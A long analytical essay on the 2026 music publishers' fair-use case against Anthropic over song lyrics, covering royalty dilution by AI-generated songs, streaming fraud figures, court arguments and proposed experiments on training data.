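Suppose the pool is $100 million, listeners play 1 billion streams, and one catalogue has 10 million of them. The catalogue has 1% of the streams, so it earns $1,000,000. Now add 20 million streams of AI songs and leave everything else alone. The catalogue still has 10 million streams, but the total is 1.02 billion, so its payment falls to about $980,400. (These round numbers imply ten cents a stream, far more than any service pays, but the percentages would be the same at realistic rates.)

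The catalogue has lost 1.96% of its income, which is also the AI songs' share of all streams. The two percentages are always equal when the royalty pool is fixed and the AI streams are extra. The result changes if the service excludes fraudulent streams, or if people play AI songs instead of human ones.

| What the 20 million AI streams do | Streams that count | Catalogue's streams | Catalogue's payment |
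|---|---|---|---|
| Add to existing listening | 1,020 million | 10 million | $980,400 |
| Add to it, but the service excludes 85% as fraud | 1,003 million | 10 million | $997,000 |
| Replace 2% of every catalogue's streams | 1,000 million | 9.8 million | $980,000 |
| Replace only other catalogues' streams | 1,000 million | 10 million | $1,000,000 |
| Replace 1 million of this catalogue's streams | 1,000 million | 9 million | $900,000 |

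A catalogue loses almost the same amount whether AI songs replace human songs evenly or add to existing listening. The loss depends much more on whose songs they replace. A catalogue loses nothing if AI streams replace only streams of other people's songs, but it loses 10% if one in twenty AI streams replaces one of its own. Publishers with many famous songs probably lose less than average, because people search for those songs by name.

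Services usually set the pool as a share of their revenue, although the publishers call it "fixed". If AI songs brought in enough subscribers to raise revenue by 2%, the catalogue in the example would lose nothing. There is little sign of this. Michigan Public reports that net interest in AI in music fell from −13% in May 2025 to −20% in November, according to surveys by the research company Luminate.

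A stream also produces two payments, one for the recording and a smaller one for the composition. Music publishers are paid for the composition, but songwriting royalties may not be due on AI songs. *AI music tops local chart* (Pyo, 2026) describes a South Korean hit whose makers earn money from distributing the recording but receive no songwriting royalties. The Korean songwriters' society, KOMCA, had received 892 applications for AI-assisted songs and registered none of them.

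The publishers say that AI songs divert royalties that human songwriters would otherwise have received. To put a figure on the loss, they would need to know how each service treats songs that have no copyright owner. If a service leaves these songs out when it calculates songwriters' shares, they don't dilute the songwriters' pool, though they may still dilute the pool for recordings. If it counts their streams and holds the money back, human songwriters lose royalties.

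### Why fraud matters so much

Pro-rata payment gives people a reason to cheat. A fraudster can pay for one subscription, have software play the same tracks constantly, and take more from the pool than the subscription put in. The musician dadadrummer, in *A Modest Proposal*, complains that people who game the system take part of everyone else's share, and says click farms were doing this well before AI songs arrived. AI makes the fraud easier to hide, because a cheat can generate thousands of tracks and spread the plays across them instead of playing a single track a million times.

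Streaming services have some defences. Spotify announced in late 2023 that it would charge for fraudulent streams and pay nothing on tracks with fewer than 1,000 streams (*New methods to compensate artists in music streaming platforms*, 2025). It later said that it had removed more than 75 million "spammy tracks" (TIME, *AI Slop Is Threatening Musicians. Can Tech Companies Stem the Tide?*, 2026).

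Fraudulent streams that these defences catch drop out of the formula, so songwriters lose nothing to them. Songwriters do lose money to the streams that get through, but it would be hard to blame that loss on Anthropic's training on songs. A fraudster whose streams all come from bots has no use for better lyrics and could upload instrumentals.

### Many uploads, few listeners

The best public figures on AI songs come from Deezer, a French streaming service that has used its own detection software since the beginning of 2025. In August 2025 it received nearly 30,000 AI-generated tracks a day, according to Michigan Public (2025). The publishers' motion cites Deezer's estimate of more than 60,000 a day by January 2026. By April the number was nearly 75,000, or 44% of all new tracks, according to Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily*. In October it was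 nearly 90,000, and AI-generated tracks made up more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to Deezer's announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026).

People hardly listen to AI-generated songs. Music Business Worldwide notes that the study the publishers cite for the 60,000 figure also put AI songs at 3% of total streams. In October the share was between 1% and 3%, although daily uploads had grown by half since January. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, and it pays no royalties on the fraudulent streams it detects. In July it announced that it would delete AI tracks linked to fraud, along with those nobody had played for several months (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés*).

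If AI songs have 3% of streams and Deezer excludes 85% of those as fraudulent, the rest make up about 0.46% of the streams it pays for. By the formula, a catalogue that would otherwise earn $1,000,000 loses about $4,600. If AI songs have only 1% of streams, the catalogue loses about $1,500. But 85% is Deezer's upper figure. If only half of the AI streams are fraudulent, the loss at a 3% share rises to about $15,200.

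These losses may be larger on other services, because Deezer removes the AI tracks it detects from its recommendations and editorial playlists. The situation in the publishers' playlist example would be much less likely on Deezer than on a service without that rule.

Of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from competing services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). In the accompanying survey, 74% of people who use streaming services thought they had none. So AI songs are reaching many real listeners who don't know it. But the 57% includes anyone with even one such track among several hundred, so AI songs could still account for a very small share of streams.

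Listeners seem to accept AI songs as replacements more readily when they don't know the songs are AI-made. In experiments described in ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026), people said on average that they were more likely to replay the AI songs than the human-made ones. When the researchers disclosed the use of AI, people became less willing to listen again or pay, mainly because pop listeners did. This helps the publishers show that AI songs can compete on quality, but it also suggests that clear labels would reduce the harm.

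Forecasts are much more alarming than the present figures. MusicRadar's *By 2028 AI music is projected to account for 20 percent* reports that CISAC, an international confederation of songwriters' and other creators' societies, expects AI music to account for 20% of streaming services' revenue by 2028. In the example, that would reduce the catalogue's payment from $1,000,000 to $800,000. The forecast is relevant because the fourth factor covers future harm. But for it to come true, AI songs would have to grow from at most 3% of Deezer's streams, most of them possibly fraudulent, to a fifth of the whole market's revenue within about two years. CISAC is also campaigning for stricter rules on AI, so its members have an interest in a high forecast.

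### Who wrote the words of the AI hits

Chart hits are better evidence of demand than uploads, though some charts require very few sales. In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", by an AI-created act called Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's chart of country downloads. Backstage Country's *AI-Created Act Breaking Rust Claims Top Spot on Billboard Country Chart* (2025) cites estimates of about 3,000 sales. AI-assisted acts had a third of the top ten on that chart that month, according to TechRound, but few people still buy downloads.

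Other AI songs have had much larger audiences. "Rubberz", released by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin, reached No. 58 on the Hot 100, Billboard's main US singles chart, in 2026. Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated Hot* (2026) calls it the chart's first AI-generated hit. In South Korea, "The Adult I Dreamed Of" reached No. 1 on the streaming service Melon in November 2026 and stayed there for more than a week.

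The important question for the case against Anthropic is who wrote the words. According to Pyo, two professional songwriters wrote the lyrics of "The Adult I Dreamed Of" themselves and used Suno, a music generator, for the melody, arrangement and vocals. Listeners particularly liked the words, which are about failing to become the adult one had imagined. Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi, likewise writes the words for the R&B act Xania Monet, and Suno turns them into songs. TechRound reports that Monet's catalogue had 44.4 million US streams and that the songs earned $52,000 in just over two months. That money may have come out of other songwriters' shares of the pool, but Jones is a human songwriter too.

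An Australian hit fits the publishers' theory even less well. A producer used AI-generated vocals and drums to make a new version of Madonna's "Like a Prayer", which reached No. 2 on the chart of Australian singles (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts*). It uses the lyrics of the 1989 original. A cover normally earns royalties for its songwriters, so AI may have increased a publisher's income in this case.

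"Rubberz" is the most likely of these hits to have AI-written lyrics, but they probably came from another company's software. The producer Medasin showed that Treblo, a music generator, produced similar vocals and reused several of the song's lyrical motifs. Fenix Flexin and the song's producer had denied using AI, but one of Treblo's founders later appeared to confirm that the song was made with the company's model. Relix's *AI-Generated Song Tops Country Sales Chart* says that the publishing data for "Walk My Walk" lists Aubierre Rivaldo Taylor as the songwriter and that details about such releases are rarely available, but the credit doesn't show whether Taylor wrote the words alone.

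None of the published accounts of these songs mentions Claude, and where the source of the lyrics is known, it is usually a person. A handful of hits cannot represent millions of uploads, and songwriters have little reason to disclose that a chatbot wrote their lyrics. But these songs have the most listeners of any AI songs, so they took more from the royalty pools than other AI songs did.

### How many AI songs have lyrics from Claude

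Deezer's figures don't show how many songs have lyrics by Claude. Its detector mainly recognises audio from particular music generators, as Michigan Public explained in 2025, and doesn't identify who wrote the lyrics. Deezer can label a track as AI-generated if Suno sings a poem by Telisha Jones, but it counts a human band's recording of a lyric by Claude as human music. The number of songs with lyrics by Claude could therefore be far below Deezer's count of AI tracks, or that count could miss some of those songs.

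Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026) criticises the industry's labelling and chart rules for the same omission. Five days later, Australia's record industry announced that a track could enter its charts only if humans had written the song. But such a rule is hard to enforce when the singer and the band are human. A song with AI lyrics and human performers also wouldn't carry the label that put off listeners in the experiments. Claude's lyrics might therefore compete more effectively in human recordings than in AI ones.

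There is no public figure for the share of AI songs that use lyrics written by Claude. The words can come from a person, an older song, the music generator, or a chatbot such as Claude or ChatGPT, and some tracks have no words. The count of nearly 120,000 requests doesn't show how many of the lyrics were recorded. Parker, Carr and colleagues (2025), in *Music and Artificial Intelligence*, collected 337 musical works made with AI and sorted them by how the artists had used it, including to generate lyrics. This is the right kind of classification, but the researchers gathered the works to study artistic trends, so they are not a random sample of what people upload to streaming services.

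Claude's part of the loss depends heavily on the unknown share of AI streams that use its lyrics. For the catalogue that loses $4,600 out of $1,000,000 to genuine AI streams on Deezer, Claude's part is $230 if it wrote the words for 5% of those streams and $2,300 if it wrote them for half. Songs in which people sing Claude's lyrics would add to both figures. But some of the songs would have come out anyway with words from another source.

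Three sets of records could replace these guesses:

- Music generators know whether a user typed in lyrics or let the software write them. If users typed in the words for 30% of songs, Claude cannot have written more than 30%, unless the generator itself gets lyrics from Claude.
- Anthropic has the lyrics that Claude wrote. It could search for a random sample of them in the databases of lyric companies such as Musixmatch, and count how many appeared in songs released later.
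- Streaming services know how often people played those songs. A single hit can have more streams than 100,000 forgotten uploads, so the share of streams matters more than the share of songs.

The search could also start from the songs. An expert could take 1,000 randomly chosen AI tracks with lyrics and look for each lyric in Claude's records. If 20 matched, Claude's share would be about 2%, give or take 0.9 percentage points. A long run of identical words would be good evidence of a match. People often edit a lyric before recording it, so the true share could be higher. Anthropic could do the search itself and report only totals, which would protect its users' privacy.

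The widespread-use test in *Campbell* would let the publishers count lyrics from Claude and from other chatbots trained on unlicensed songs. They couldn't count Telisha Jones's poems or Madonna's lyrics, because no AI company's training produced those words. They could count lyrics from music generators only to the extent that those generators also learned to write lyrics from unlicensed songs. Even under the broadest reading of the test, the publishers would need to know how many AI songs have AI-written words.

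### What studies of creators' income have found

Another approach skips these steps and measures whether songwriters are earning less. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI* (Makridis, 2026) summarises the closest study, which is by the same author and covers artists in general. That study measures an occupation's exposure by how many of its tasks a language model could do or substantially help with. It then compares more exposed artistic occupations with less exposed ones, before and after chatbots spread in late 2022.

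Economists call this method difference-in-differences. If pay rose by 3% in the more exposed occupations and by 5% in the others, the method would attribute a loss of two percentage points to AI. It assumes that pay in both groups would have changed at the same rate without AI.

Makridis combined data on payroll jobs with household surveys that capture more freelance income, and with a survey that followed the same workers over time and asked how they used AI. Earnings showed no clear collapse in the occupations more exposed to AI. Most estimates were close to zero, and some were slightly positive. The employment results were less consistent, and some suggested slower growth in those occupations. Hours changed more clearly than pay, and artists said they used AI mostly for early work such as finding ideas and drafting.

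This is some evidence against a sudden, general fall in artists' pay, so it helps Anthropic modestly. It is much weaker evidence about lyrics, because songwriters are a small part of the group and a loss among them might not show up in the average for all artists. Royalties also arrive long after the work, so a survey of current pay may miss a decline that has already started. Makridis warns that the results do not rule out displacement, and thinks hiring and contracting may change before wages do.

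A study of illustrators gives the publishers more support. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) examined Pixiv, a Japanese website where people post drawings, often of characters from series such as Pokémon. Illustrators reduced their uploads more if they worked on series that had a larger influx of AI images. These illustrators also began to avoid tags that were common on AI images, and drew characters from a wider range of series.

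Judge Chhabria worried about this kind of effect in *Kadrey*. This is better evidence than the interviews the publishers quote, because Kim and colleagues measured behavior rather than fears. However, they measured only uploads and not income. The effect may also be different in music, since many listeners want a particular singer, while someone who wants a picture of a Pokémon character may accept almost any good one.

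Researchers could use streaming data for a similar study of songwriters. Some genres have attracted many more AI songs than others, so researchers could compare human songwriters' royalties across genres before and after the AI songs arrived. Deezer removed AI tracks from its recommendations, which allows a second comparison. If human songs in the most affected genres then did better on Deezer than on services that kept recommending AI tracks, the difference would be a fair estimate of what the recommendations cost songwriters. Neither comparison would separate the effect of lyrics from the effects of melodies and voices.

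### Jingles and commissioned songs

Losses outside streaming could be much larger for each song, because one AI lyric can replace a paid job and the whole loss falls on one person, while streaming losses are spread over everyone in the royalty pool. Suppose a songwriter earns $30,000 a year by writing 20 jingle lyrics for $1,500 each. If four clients use Claude instead, the songwriter loses $6,000, or a fifth of that income. A songwriter earning $30,000 from streaming would lose about $900 if AI songs took 3% of the royalties, and about $140 at the 0.46% share calculated from Deezer's figures.

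The connection to Claude is also much more direct, with no playlist or algorithm in between. Wedding songs, company anthems and songs for games or children's videos could work the same way. Makridis's point about contracting also applies here, since a client can stop commissioning lyrics long before artists' average pay changes.

But this market is hard to measure, because no service counts jingles as Deezer counts tracks, and when a client never calls a songwriter, there is no cancelled contract to record the lost work. Advertising agencies' records could show whether they commission fewer lyrics than they did in 2022, and songwriters' invoices could show whether fees have fallen. Comparing lyricists with composers of instrumental music would help separate the effect of chatbots from a general decline in advertising work, though composers now face competition from music generators.

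Counting one lost job for each lyric also gives a maximum, since some clients would never have paid for a lyric. A client who would have paid for both words and music may still hire someone for the music. Even when a commission is lost, the fee would normally have gone to a songwriter or a production company, so a music publisher usually loses money only if it would have shared in that fee or owned rights in the finished song.

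## April to September 2026: Anthropic's answer and the publishers' reply

On 20 April 2026 Anthropic answered the publishers' motion and asked for summary judgment itself. The publishers replied on 17 August, and Anthropic filed its own reply on 8 September. According to Complete Music Update's *Universal Music has shot itself in the foot over AI fair use* (2026), Anthropic called the market-dilution theory "not legally viable" and said that the publishers had also failed to show undisputed harm. The first argument would defeat the publishers' case on new lyrics however many Claude writes, while the second would mean that they or another plaintiff could try again with better figures.

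### What Universal told its investors

On 5 March 2026, 18 days before the publishers filed their motion, Universal Music Group held a call with analysts about its 2025 results. Michael Nash, its chief digital officer, said that in terms of revenue the company saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue for UMG". Music Business Worldwide's *Sir Lucian Grainge talks AI strategy, Downtown, D2C, superfans, and more* (2026) gives the company's reasons. The ten leading AI acts of 2025 had less than 0.015% of the US streams of the top 50,000 artists. Nash put genuine listening to AI music at less than 0.5%, and cited Deezer's finding that most streams of AI tracks were fraudulent.

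Nash also told investors that services were already receiving 60,000 AI tracks a day, so nobody had to theorise about saturation. This may hurt the publishers more than the sentence Anthropic quoted, because their natural reply is that the fourth factor covers future harm, and Nash had said that the surge in AI tracks had already happened without materially damaging Universal.

He repeated the point twice that spring. *Brief of Amici Curiae Copyright Law Professors* (Lee and Tushnet, 2026), which supports Anthropic, quotes him telling a conference on 11 March that the case for dilution risk had been "massively over-extrapolated from a few anecdotes". *On… Universal, Spotify, Virgin, and the 'leakage' causing analyst discomfort* (Ingham) reports that on 29 April he said Universal's 2025 share of the recorded-music market was its highest since 2013, and called this "empirical disproof" that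 AI dilution was behind any loss of share.

But part of Nash's explanation helps the publishers. Universal's contracts require streaming services to exclude purely AI-generated tracks when they calculate its share of streams. Universal may therefore have avoided dilution because it was powerful enough to demand that protection, which a songwriter with a small publisher may not have. Nash was speaking for Universal's parent company, not for Concord or ABKCO. Anthropic said in September, according to PayAuthors, that Universal had publicly denied any competitive harm to music publishing, but Nash's remarks in March and April were about the company's total revenue and its share of recorded music.

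"Material" also means something different to investors than to a court. Universal's revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was €3.605 billion, so an investor could ignore a loss of 0.1%, or about €3.6 million, that a judge might consider material.

Even so, Concord Music Group and the other publishers have to explain why Nash's statements contradict their claim in March that AI-generated works are reducing their streaming revenue. His statements are probably enough to stop the publishers from winning on streaming losses without a trial, since a reasonable jury could believe him. They help Anthropic's own motion less, because a jury could also decide that he was reassuring shareholders. They don't cover jingles or other commissions, and they don't undermine the dilution theory itself, because a type of loss can count in law even if Universal has not suffered it yet.

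### Substitution and competition

Anthropic's legal objection would defeat the theory. Complete Music Update reports that the company's lawyers wrote that fair use is "anchored on the problem of substitution, not competition". They said the important question is whether Anthropic used a work for much the same purpose as the original, not whether "a transformative use facilitated the entry of a new competitor".

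The publishers also say that substitution is the problem, and quote the Supreme Court calling it copyright's "bête noire". The two sides disagree about whether a song can substitute for another without copying any of it. Anthropic's wording does not settle this, because it turns a question about the market, the fourth fair use factor, into one about purpose, the first. If purpose decided both factors, judges would have no reason to consider the market separately.

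The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, makes a better argument in its *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). It relies on *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), in which the Second Circuit held that Google could copy whole books to build a search engine that showed short snippets. The court accepted that some people would find a fact in a snippet and no longer need the book, but it did not count those lost sales against Google because nobody owns facts. EFF says the same reasoning should apply when a listener is happy with a new song in a familiar style, because nobody owns a style.

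This answers the publishers' argument from the words "effect of the use" better than the comparison with schoolchildren in *Bartz* does. Google had copied the books and the copying cost authors some sales, but the court still did not count those lost sales. However, the decision does not bind Judge Lee, and the snippets were not new books. A reader who wants a date may need only one sentence, but a new song gives a listener a complete work of the same kind as the old one. Judge Chhabria would add that the model learned to write the new song from other authors' protected expression.

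Lee and Tushnet rely on a decision that does bind Judge Lee, *Yonay v. Paramount Pictures* (2026). The heirs of a journalist whose magazine article had inspired *Top Gun* sued over the sequel. They lost because the sequel and the article shared only unprotected elements, such as facts and ideas. In the Ninth Circuit's words, "what is protected is not similar, and what is similar is not protected." The professors say, correctly, that this also describes a new lyric in an old genre. But *Yonay* decided whether the sequel infringed, and the publishers' dilution claim does not depend on the new lyrics infringing.

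The professors also argue that counting dilution as a harm would violate the First Amendment. They say that a person who writes a lawful song with Claude is speaking, and that a court that treats the song as a harm penalises one class of songwriters for using AI. They warn that an injunction could stop people from using Claude to write lyrics at all. This is a good reason to be careful about the remedy but a weaker reason to reject the theory, because a judge could make Anthropic pay for its copying without forbidding anyone to write or release a song.

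### *Warhol* and the purpose of training

The two sides also disagree about why Anthropic copied the lyrics, and both rely on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*. In 1984 *Vanity Fair* paid the photographer Lynn Goldsmith $400 so that Andy Warhol could use her portrait of Prince as the basis for one illustration. Warhol made a series of portraits from it. When Prince died in 2016, the foundation that owns Warhol's copyrights licensed a different picture from the series to the magazine's publisher for $10,000, and Goldsmith got nothing.

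The foundation said that Warhol had turned a photograph of a vulnerable young man into a comment on celebrity. The Supreme Court held that a new meaning was not enough. It considered only the 2016 licence, not Warhol's creation of the series. Goldsmith also licensed her photographs to magazines for stories about Prince, so the two pictures had much the same purpose in that setting. The Court contrasted this use with Warhol's paintings of Campbell's soup cans. The company's label exists to sell soup, and Warhol used it to comment on consumerism.

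Anthropic says the purpose of training is to "help Claude understand human language" and to support science, business and education, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Seeks Court Victory in AI Copyright Dispute Over Song Lyrics* (2026). People generally buy songs for other reasons. The publishers reply that Anthropic cannot say "with a straight face" that it copied "American Pie" and "What a Wonderful World" to teach Claude to write code or carry out drug research, according to MLex's *Music publishers say Claude AI does not 'transform' copied lyrics* (2026).

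In September Anthropic said that the publishers were merging training and outputs into one use, and that *Warhol* forbids this. According to PayAuthors, it also said that the purpose of training cannot be to reproduce lyrics, because people can already read them free online and Claude has guardrails against giving them out.

Anthropic is right that *Warhol* requires a judge to consider each use separately, so a judge could find that training was fair but reciting "American Pie" was not. But the purpose of training a model depends on what the developer wants the model to do, and Anthropic itself describes that purpose by citing Claude's outputs in science and business. If those outputs help to show why Anthropic trained Claude, it is hard to see why the lyrics Claude writes should not. The guardrails are weak evidence of purpose for models trained before Anthropic strengthened those guardrails.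 *Warhol* also requires judges to consider what the copier did with the work, not only what it says it intended.

The publishers are right that lyrics probably contributed little to Claude's coding. But lyrics may have contributed to its grasp of idiom, rhyme and informal English, which it uses in many tasks besides writing songs. Calling the purpose of the copying "lyrics" leaves out that possible contribution. "Human language" is also a flawed description, because it is broad enough to cover almost any text.

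A win on purpose would help Anthropic a great deal, but on Judge Chhabria's reasoning it would not answer the dilution theory.

### Who makes the output

Anthropic says that when Claude gives out a lyric, the direct infringer is the person who asked for it. A company is directly liable only for copying that it does itself, a requirement lawyers call volitional conduct. This argument became more important when the publishers dropped their claims that Anthropic was liable for infringement by its users. To win damages for the copies in Claude's answers, they now have to show that Anthropic itself made those copies.

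The publishers rely on *VHT v. Zillow*, in which the Ninth Circuit said a company acts volitionally if it controls the copying or selects the material. They say Anthropic did both, because it chose the training text and runs the system that produces the answers. According to PayAuthors, they added in August that the guardrails prove Anthropic controls what Claude gives out. They also quote testimony from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models shouldn't output copyrighted content because it is "against the law to do so".

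The argument from guardrails could reward developers for installing none, because they could then deny having any control. The publishers have a better reason for holding Anthropic responsible, which is that Claude supplies words the user may never have seen. The person who asked for a song about Buddy Holly's death did not name "American Pie" and could hardly have chosen to copy it. EFF compares Claude to the video recorder, which the Supreme Court allowed Sony to sell in 1984 even though some owners used it to copy films, but a video recorder copies only what its owner feeds into it. Anthropic has a stronger case when someone evades the guardrails on purpose.

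If a judge accepts Anthropic's view of who makes the copies, the copies' effect on the market could also become irrelevant to the case about training. Lee and Tushnet compare training to Warhol's work on the series in 1984, and users' outputs to the later licence. They say a judge should treat each output as a separate use by the user if Anthropic has reasonable guardrails. EFF goes further and says the fair-use analysis should not consider what third parties do with Claude.

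EFF's own example, the Google case, counts against such a strict rule. In deciding whether Google's copying was fair, the Second Circuit asked whether the snippets people saw could replace the books, even though those people had typed in the search terms.

For new lyrics, EFF can fairly say that people do some of the writing themselves, and it notes that the Copyright Office has registered more than 6,000 works that people made with AI. But almost any effect on a market depends on someone else's choice, such as a customer's decision to buy one product instead of another. How much the user writes is better evidence of how much of the harm comes from training. Claude writes most of the lyrics when someone asks for "a happy song about my bakery". If a songwriter uses one of Claude's lines and rewrites the rest, Claude contributes very little, and the song might have appeared anyway.

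### Would Claude write worse songs without the lyrics?

Even if Judge Lee accepts the dilution theory, the publishers would still need to connect the competition to Anthropic's copying, and Anthropic's factual case is strongest on that point. Anthropic says it needed essentially all the public text on the web and did not go looking for lyrics, which were a tiny part of the hundreds of billions of words it collected. It also says no single item in the training text matters much. "What matters is having a large and diverse set of materials," its lawyers wrote, as quoted in MLex's *Anthropic files reply for judgment against music publishers' US copyright claims* (2026).

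Rough arithmetic suggests that Anthropic is right about the songs in the lawsuit. If the training text has 300 billion words and the average lyric has 300, the 499 songs have about 150,000 words in total, or 0.00005% of the text. Popular lyrics appear on many sites, but even if Anthropic collected each one 100 times, their share would be only 0.005%.

Research on how models improve with more text gives an idea of what that share is worth. Lee and Tushnet cite a 2020 OpenAI paper whose lead author was Jared Kaplan, now of Anthropic. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's average error in predicting text follows a simple rule when nothing else limits it:

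error ∝ 1 / *D*^0.095

where *D* is the amount of training text. By this rule, removing 0.005% of the text would raise the average error by about 0.0005%.

However, that error is an average over everything the model predicts, from tax forms to recipes. If lyrics made up 1% of the training text, removing all of them would raise the average error by only about 0.1%, but the model might become much worse at writing songs. The rule supports Anthropic's general point that each text matters little, but it cannot show how much lyrics as a group contributed to the model's ability to write lyrics.

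For the 499 songs, Anthropic's conclusion probably holds anyway, because Claude would still have learned from all the others. If the training text had the lyrics to a million songs, the 499 would be about one in every 2,000. Someone choosing between two jingles would not notice that the model behind one of them had never seen "American Pie". The claim that no particular work mattered therefore answers the dilution argument well but the recitation argument poorly, because recitation depends on the particular song.

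It is much harder to say how Claude would write if it had been trained on no lyrics. It would still have learned rhyme and metre from poems, hymns and nursery rhymes, and read reviews and songwriting guides that describe how songs work. But it would have seen far fewer examples of how a chorus changes meaning after the second verse, or how a singer can stretch a plain phrase over a melody. It would probably write competent verse that was often awkward to sing. A more capable model might make up for some of this by following written advice about songwriting.

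*Kadrey* left unclear which of these comparisons a judge should use. The publishers need Judge Lee to choose the one without any unlicensed lyrics, because they have almost no chance of showing that the 499 songs alone made Claude a stronger competitor.

### What an experiment could show

An expert could test this by training several versions of a smaller model and comparing the songs they write.

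| Training text | What worse songs than the full version's would show |
|---|---|
| Everything except the 499 songs | The works in suit made a difference |
| Everything except unlicensed lyrics | Unlicensed lyrics as a group made a difference |
| Unlicensed lyrics replaced with the same amount of poetry and prose | Lyrics taught the model something that other writing did not |
| Unlicensed lyrics replaced with licensed and out-of-copyright lyrics | Anthropic gained something from unlicensed lyrics that it could not get from the others |

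People who commission lyrics for a living could then read pairs of songs written to the same brief, without knowing which model wrote which, and pick the one they would use. The number of comparisons they would need is roughly

*n* = 1.96 / (*p* − 0.5)²

where *p* is the share of comparisons that the full version wins. (This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.) If the full version wins 60% of the time, about 200 comparisons are enough. If it wins 52%, the expert needs about 4,900. If it wins 50.1%, which is probably generous for the effect of the 499 songs, the expert needs about two million. The other three tests are much more practical.

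Removing the main lyric sites would not remove all the lyrics, because they also appear in forum posts and news articles, so the expert would have to search the text for matching lines. Two models trained on identical text can differ by chance, so each version needs several training runs. A small model may also depend on lyrics more or less than Claude does. Training the versions at three or four sizes would help, because the expert could see whether the gap between versions shrinks as the models grow.

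Adding lyrics gradually would also be useful. If the model's songs stopped improving after 20,000 lyrics, Anthropic could probably have used a modest licensed collection. If they were still improving after a million, Anthropic's claim to need a very large amount of text would be more convincing, but so would the publishers' claim that their lyrics had value.

A cheaper method is to calculate influence functions, which estimate how removing one training text would change a model's likelihood of writing a particular passage. Anthropic's researchers applied the method to large language models in 2023. An expert could take 1,000 new lyrics written by Claude and check whether the most influential training texts were other lyrics, or poems and advertising copy. The estimates are approximate and don't measure the quality of a song, but they would be better evidence than either side's general account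 of how training works.

The last row of the table raises a problem for the publishers. If a model trained on licensed lyrics writes equally good songs, songwriters would have faced the same competition even if Anthropic had paid for everything it used. The publishers would then have lost mainly the licence fee, and Judges Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost training fees. The publishers can reply that they could have charged enough to cover the competition, or refused to let a chatbot write songs at all. But they already license works to companies that make AI music, which suggests they will accept competition from AI songs at the right price.

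According to PayAuthors, Anthropic cited expert evidence in September that Claude had not reduced interest in online lyrics and that the current guardrails were "extremely effective". This is useful evidence on whether Claude replaces lyric sites, and it resembles the study of book sales that helped Meta win *Kadrey*, but it cannot show whether training on lyrics made Claude better at writing new ones.

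### If Anthropic did not need the lyrics

According to PayAuthors, the publishers argued in August that if Anthropic had no particular need for their lyrics, as it claimed, it had no justification under *Warhol* for copying them.

Under that decision, a commercial use with much the same purpose as the original usually needs "some other justification for copying". One justification is that the copier could not achieve its purpose otherwise. A parody, for example, has to borrow from its target so that people recognise what is being parodied. In *Google v. Oracle*, Google copied part of a programming language so that programmers could use skills they already had. Anthropic did not need "What a Wonderful World" in that way, because it could have trained Claude on something else.

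Anthropic replies that it needed the whole collection and that the lyrics came with it. This argument has some force, because if one owner could defeat fair use by showing that a model would work without its texts, every owner could, and together they could remove nearly everything the model needed. But the same reasoning works against Anthropic on market harm. If a developer could escape responsibility by showing that each text had a negligible effect, no owner could ever prove harm, even if the copying had ruined the market for all of them.

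Calling the lyrics a "byproduct" also explains only how Anthropic collected them, not why it kept them. The guardrails have to recognise the publishers' lyrics in Claude's answers, so Anthropic could presumably use similar software to find many of them in its training text. By its own account, it would lose very little by leaving them out. Finding them would have been harder before the lawsuit, when Anthropic had no list of the publishers' songs, but that excuse is weaker for models it trained later. The fine-tuning examples are even harder to call a byproduct if, as the publishers say, Anthropic's reviewers chose answers with accurate lyrics.

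But the publishers' argument depends on the dispute about purpose. In *Warhol* the Court said that a separate justification for copying matters most when the two works have similar purposes, or when the new work might replace the original. If Judge Lee decides that Anthropic copied lyrics to teach a general-purpose model about language, that new purpose provides most of the justification, and Anthropic may not need to justify copying each song. If she decides that it copied them so that Claude could supply lyrics, its lack of need to copy them becomes a serious problem.

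Like Kaplan's testimony, the argument weakens the publishers' claim that the copying caused the competition from Claude's songs. If lyrics did make Claude a much better songwriter, the publishers have a stronger case on dilution, but Anthropic also has a better reason for having used them. The publishers can reduce this tension by saying that Anthropic didn't need their 499 songs in particular but did benefit from unlicensed lyrics as a whole. That position is consistent and has some legal support, since courts consider the particular use under *Warhol* and what would happen if everyone did the same under *Campbell*. But to prove that benefit, the publishers would need evidence about how Claude learned to write songs, like the evidence from the experiments.

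## October to December 2026: the hearings and what the judge asked

Judge Lee heard both summary-judgment motions in San Jose on 21 October 2026 and held a further hearing on 30 October. She does not appear to have ruled on either motion by early December.

The October hearing was originally scheduled for 15 July. According to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), Judge Lee paused the case for 90 days in April on her own initiative, after the publishers tried to drop their claims about users' infringement. She also paused the publishers' second suit and a similar one by the music company BMG, though Anthropic had asked her to pause only the second suit. Because of the delay, the hearing took place three weeks after the Third Circuit ruled against Ross, so both sides could use an appeals court's decision on AI training in their arguments.

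### Demand for Claude's lyrics and demand for the publishers' songs

At the October hearing, the publishers' lawyer, Matt Oppenheim, argued that AI-written lyrics could crowd the market and cited nearly 120,000 lyric requests. EconoTimes reports that Judge Lee asked the publishers to explain how Claude's ability to write lyrics supports their claim that demand for their works is under threat.

The count does not answer that question, because it shows that people want lyrics from Claude, while the fourth factor concerns demand for the publishers' songs. Requests to Claude can rise without that demand falling. A karaoke bar still needs "American Pie" even if its customers get birthday songs from a chatbot. But an advertiser with the budget for one song may choose between licensing an old one and using a new one. The publishers' best answer would be evidence about customers like that advertiser.

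Anthropic has to prove fair use. Judge Lee did not necessarily shift that burden by putting the question to the publishers, since only they can explain their own theory.

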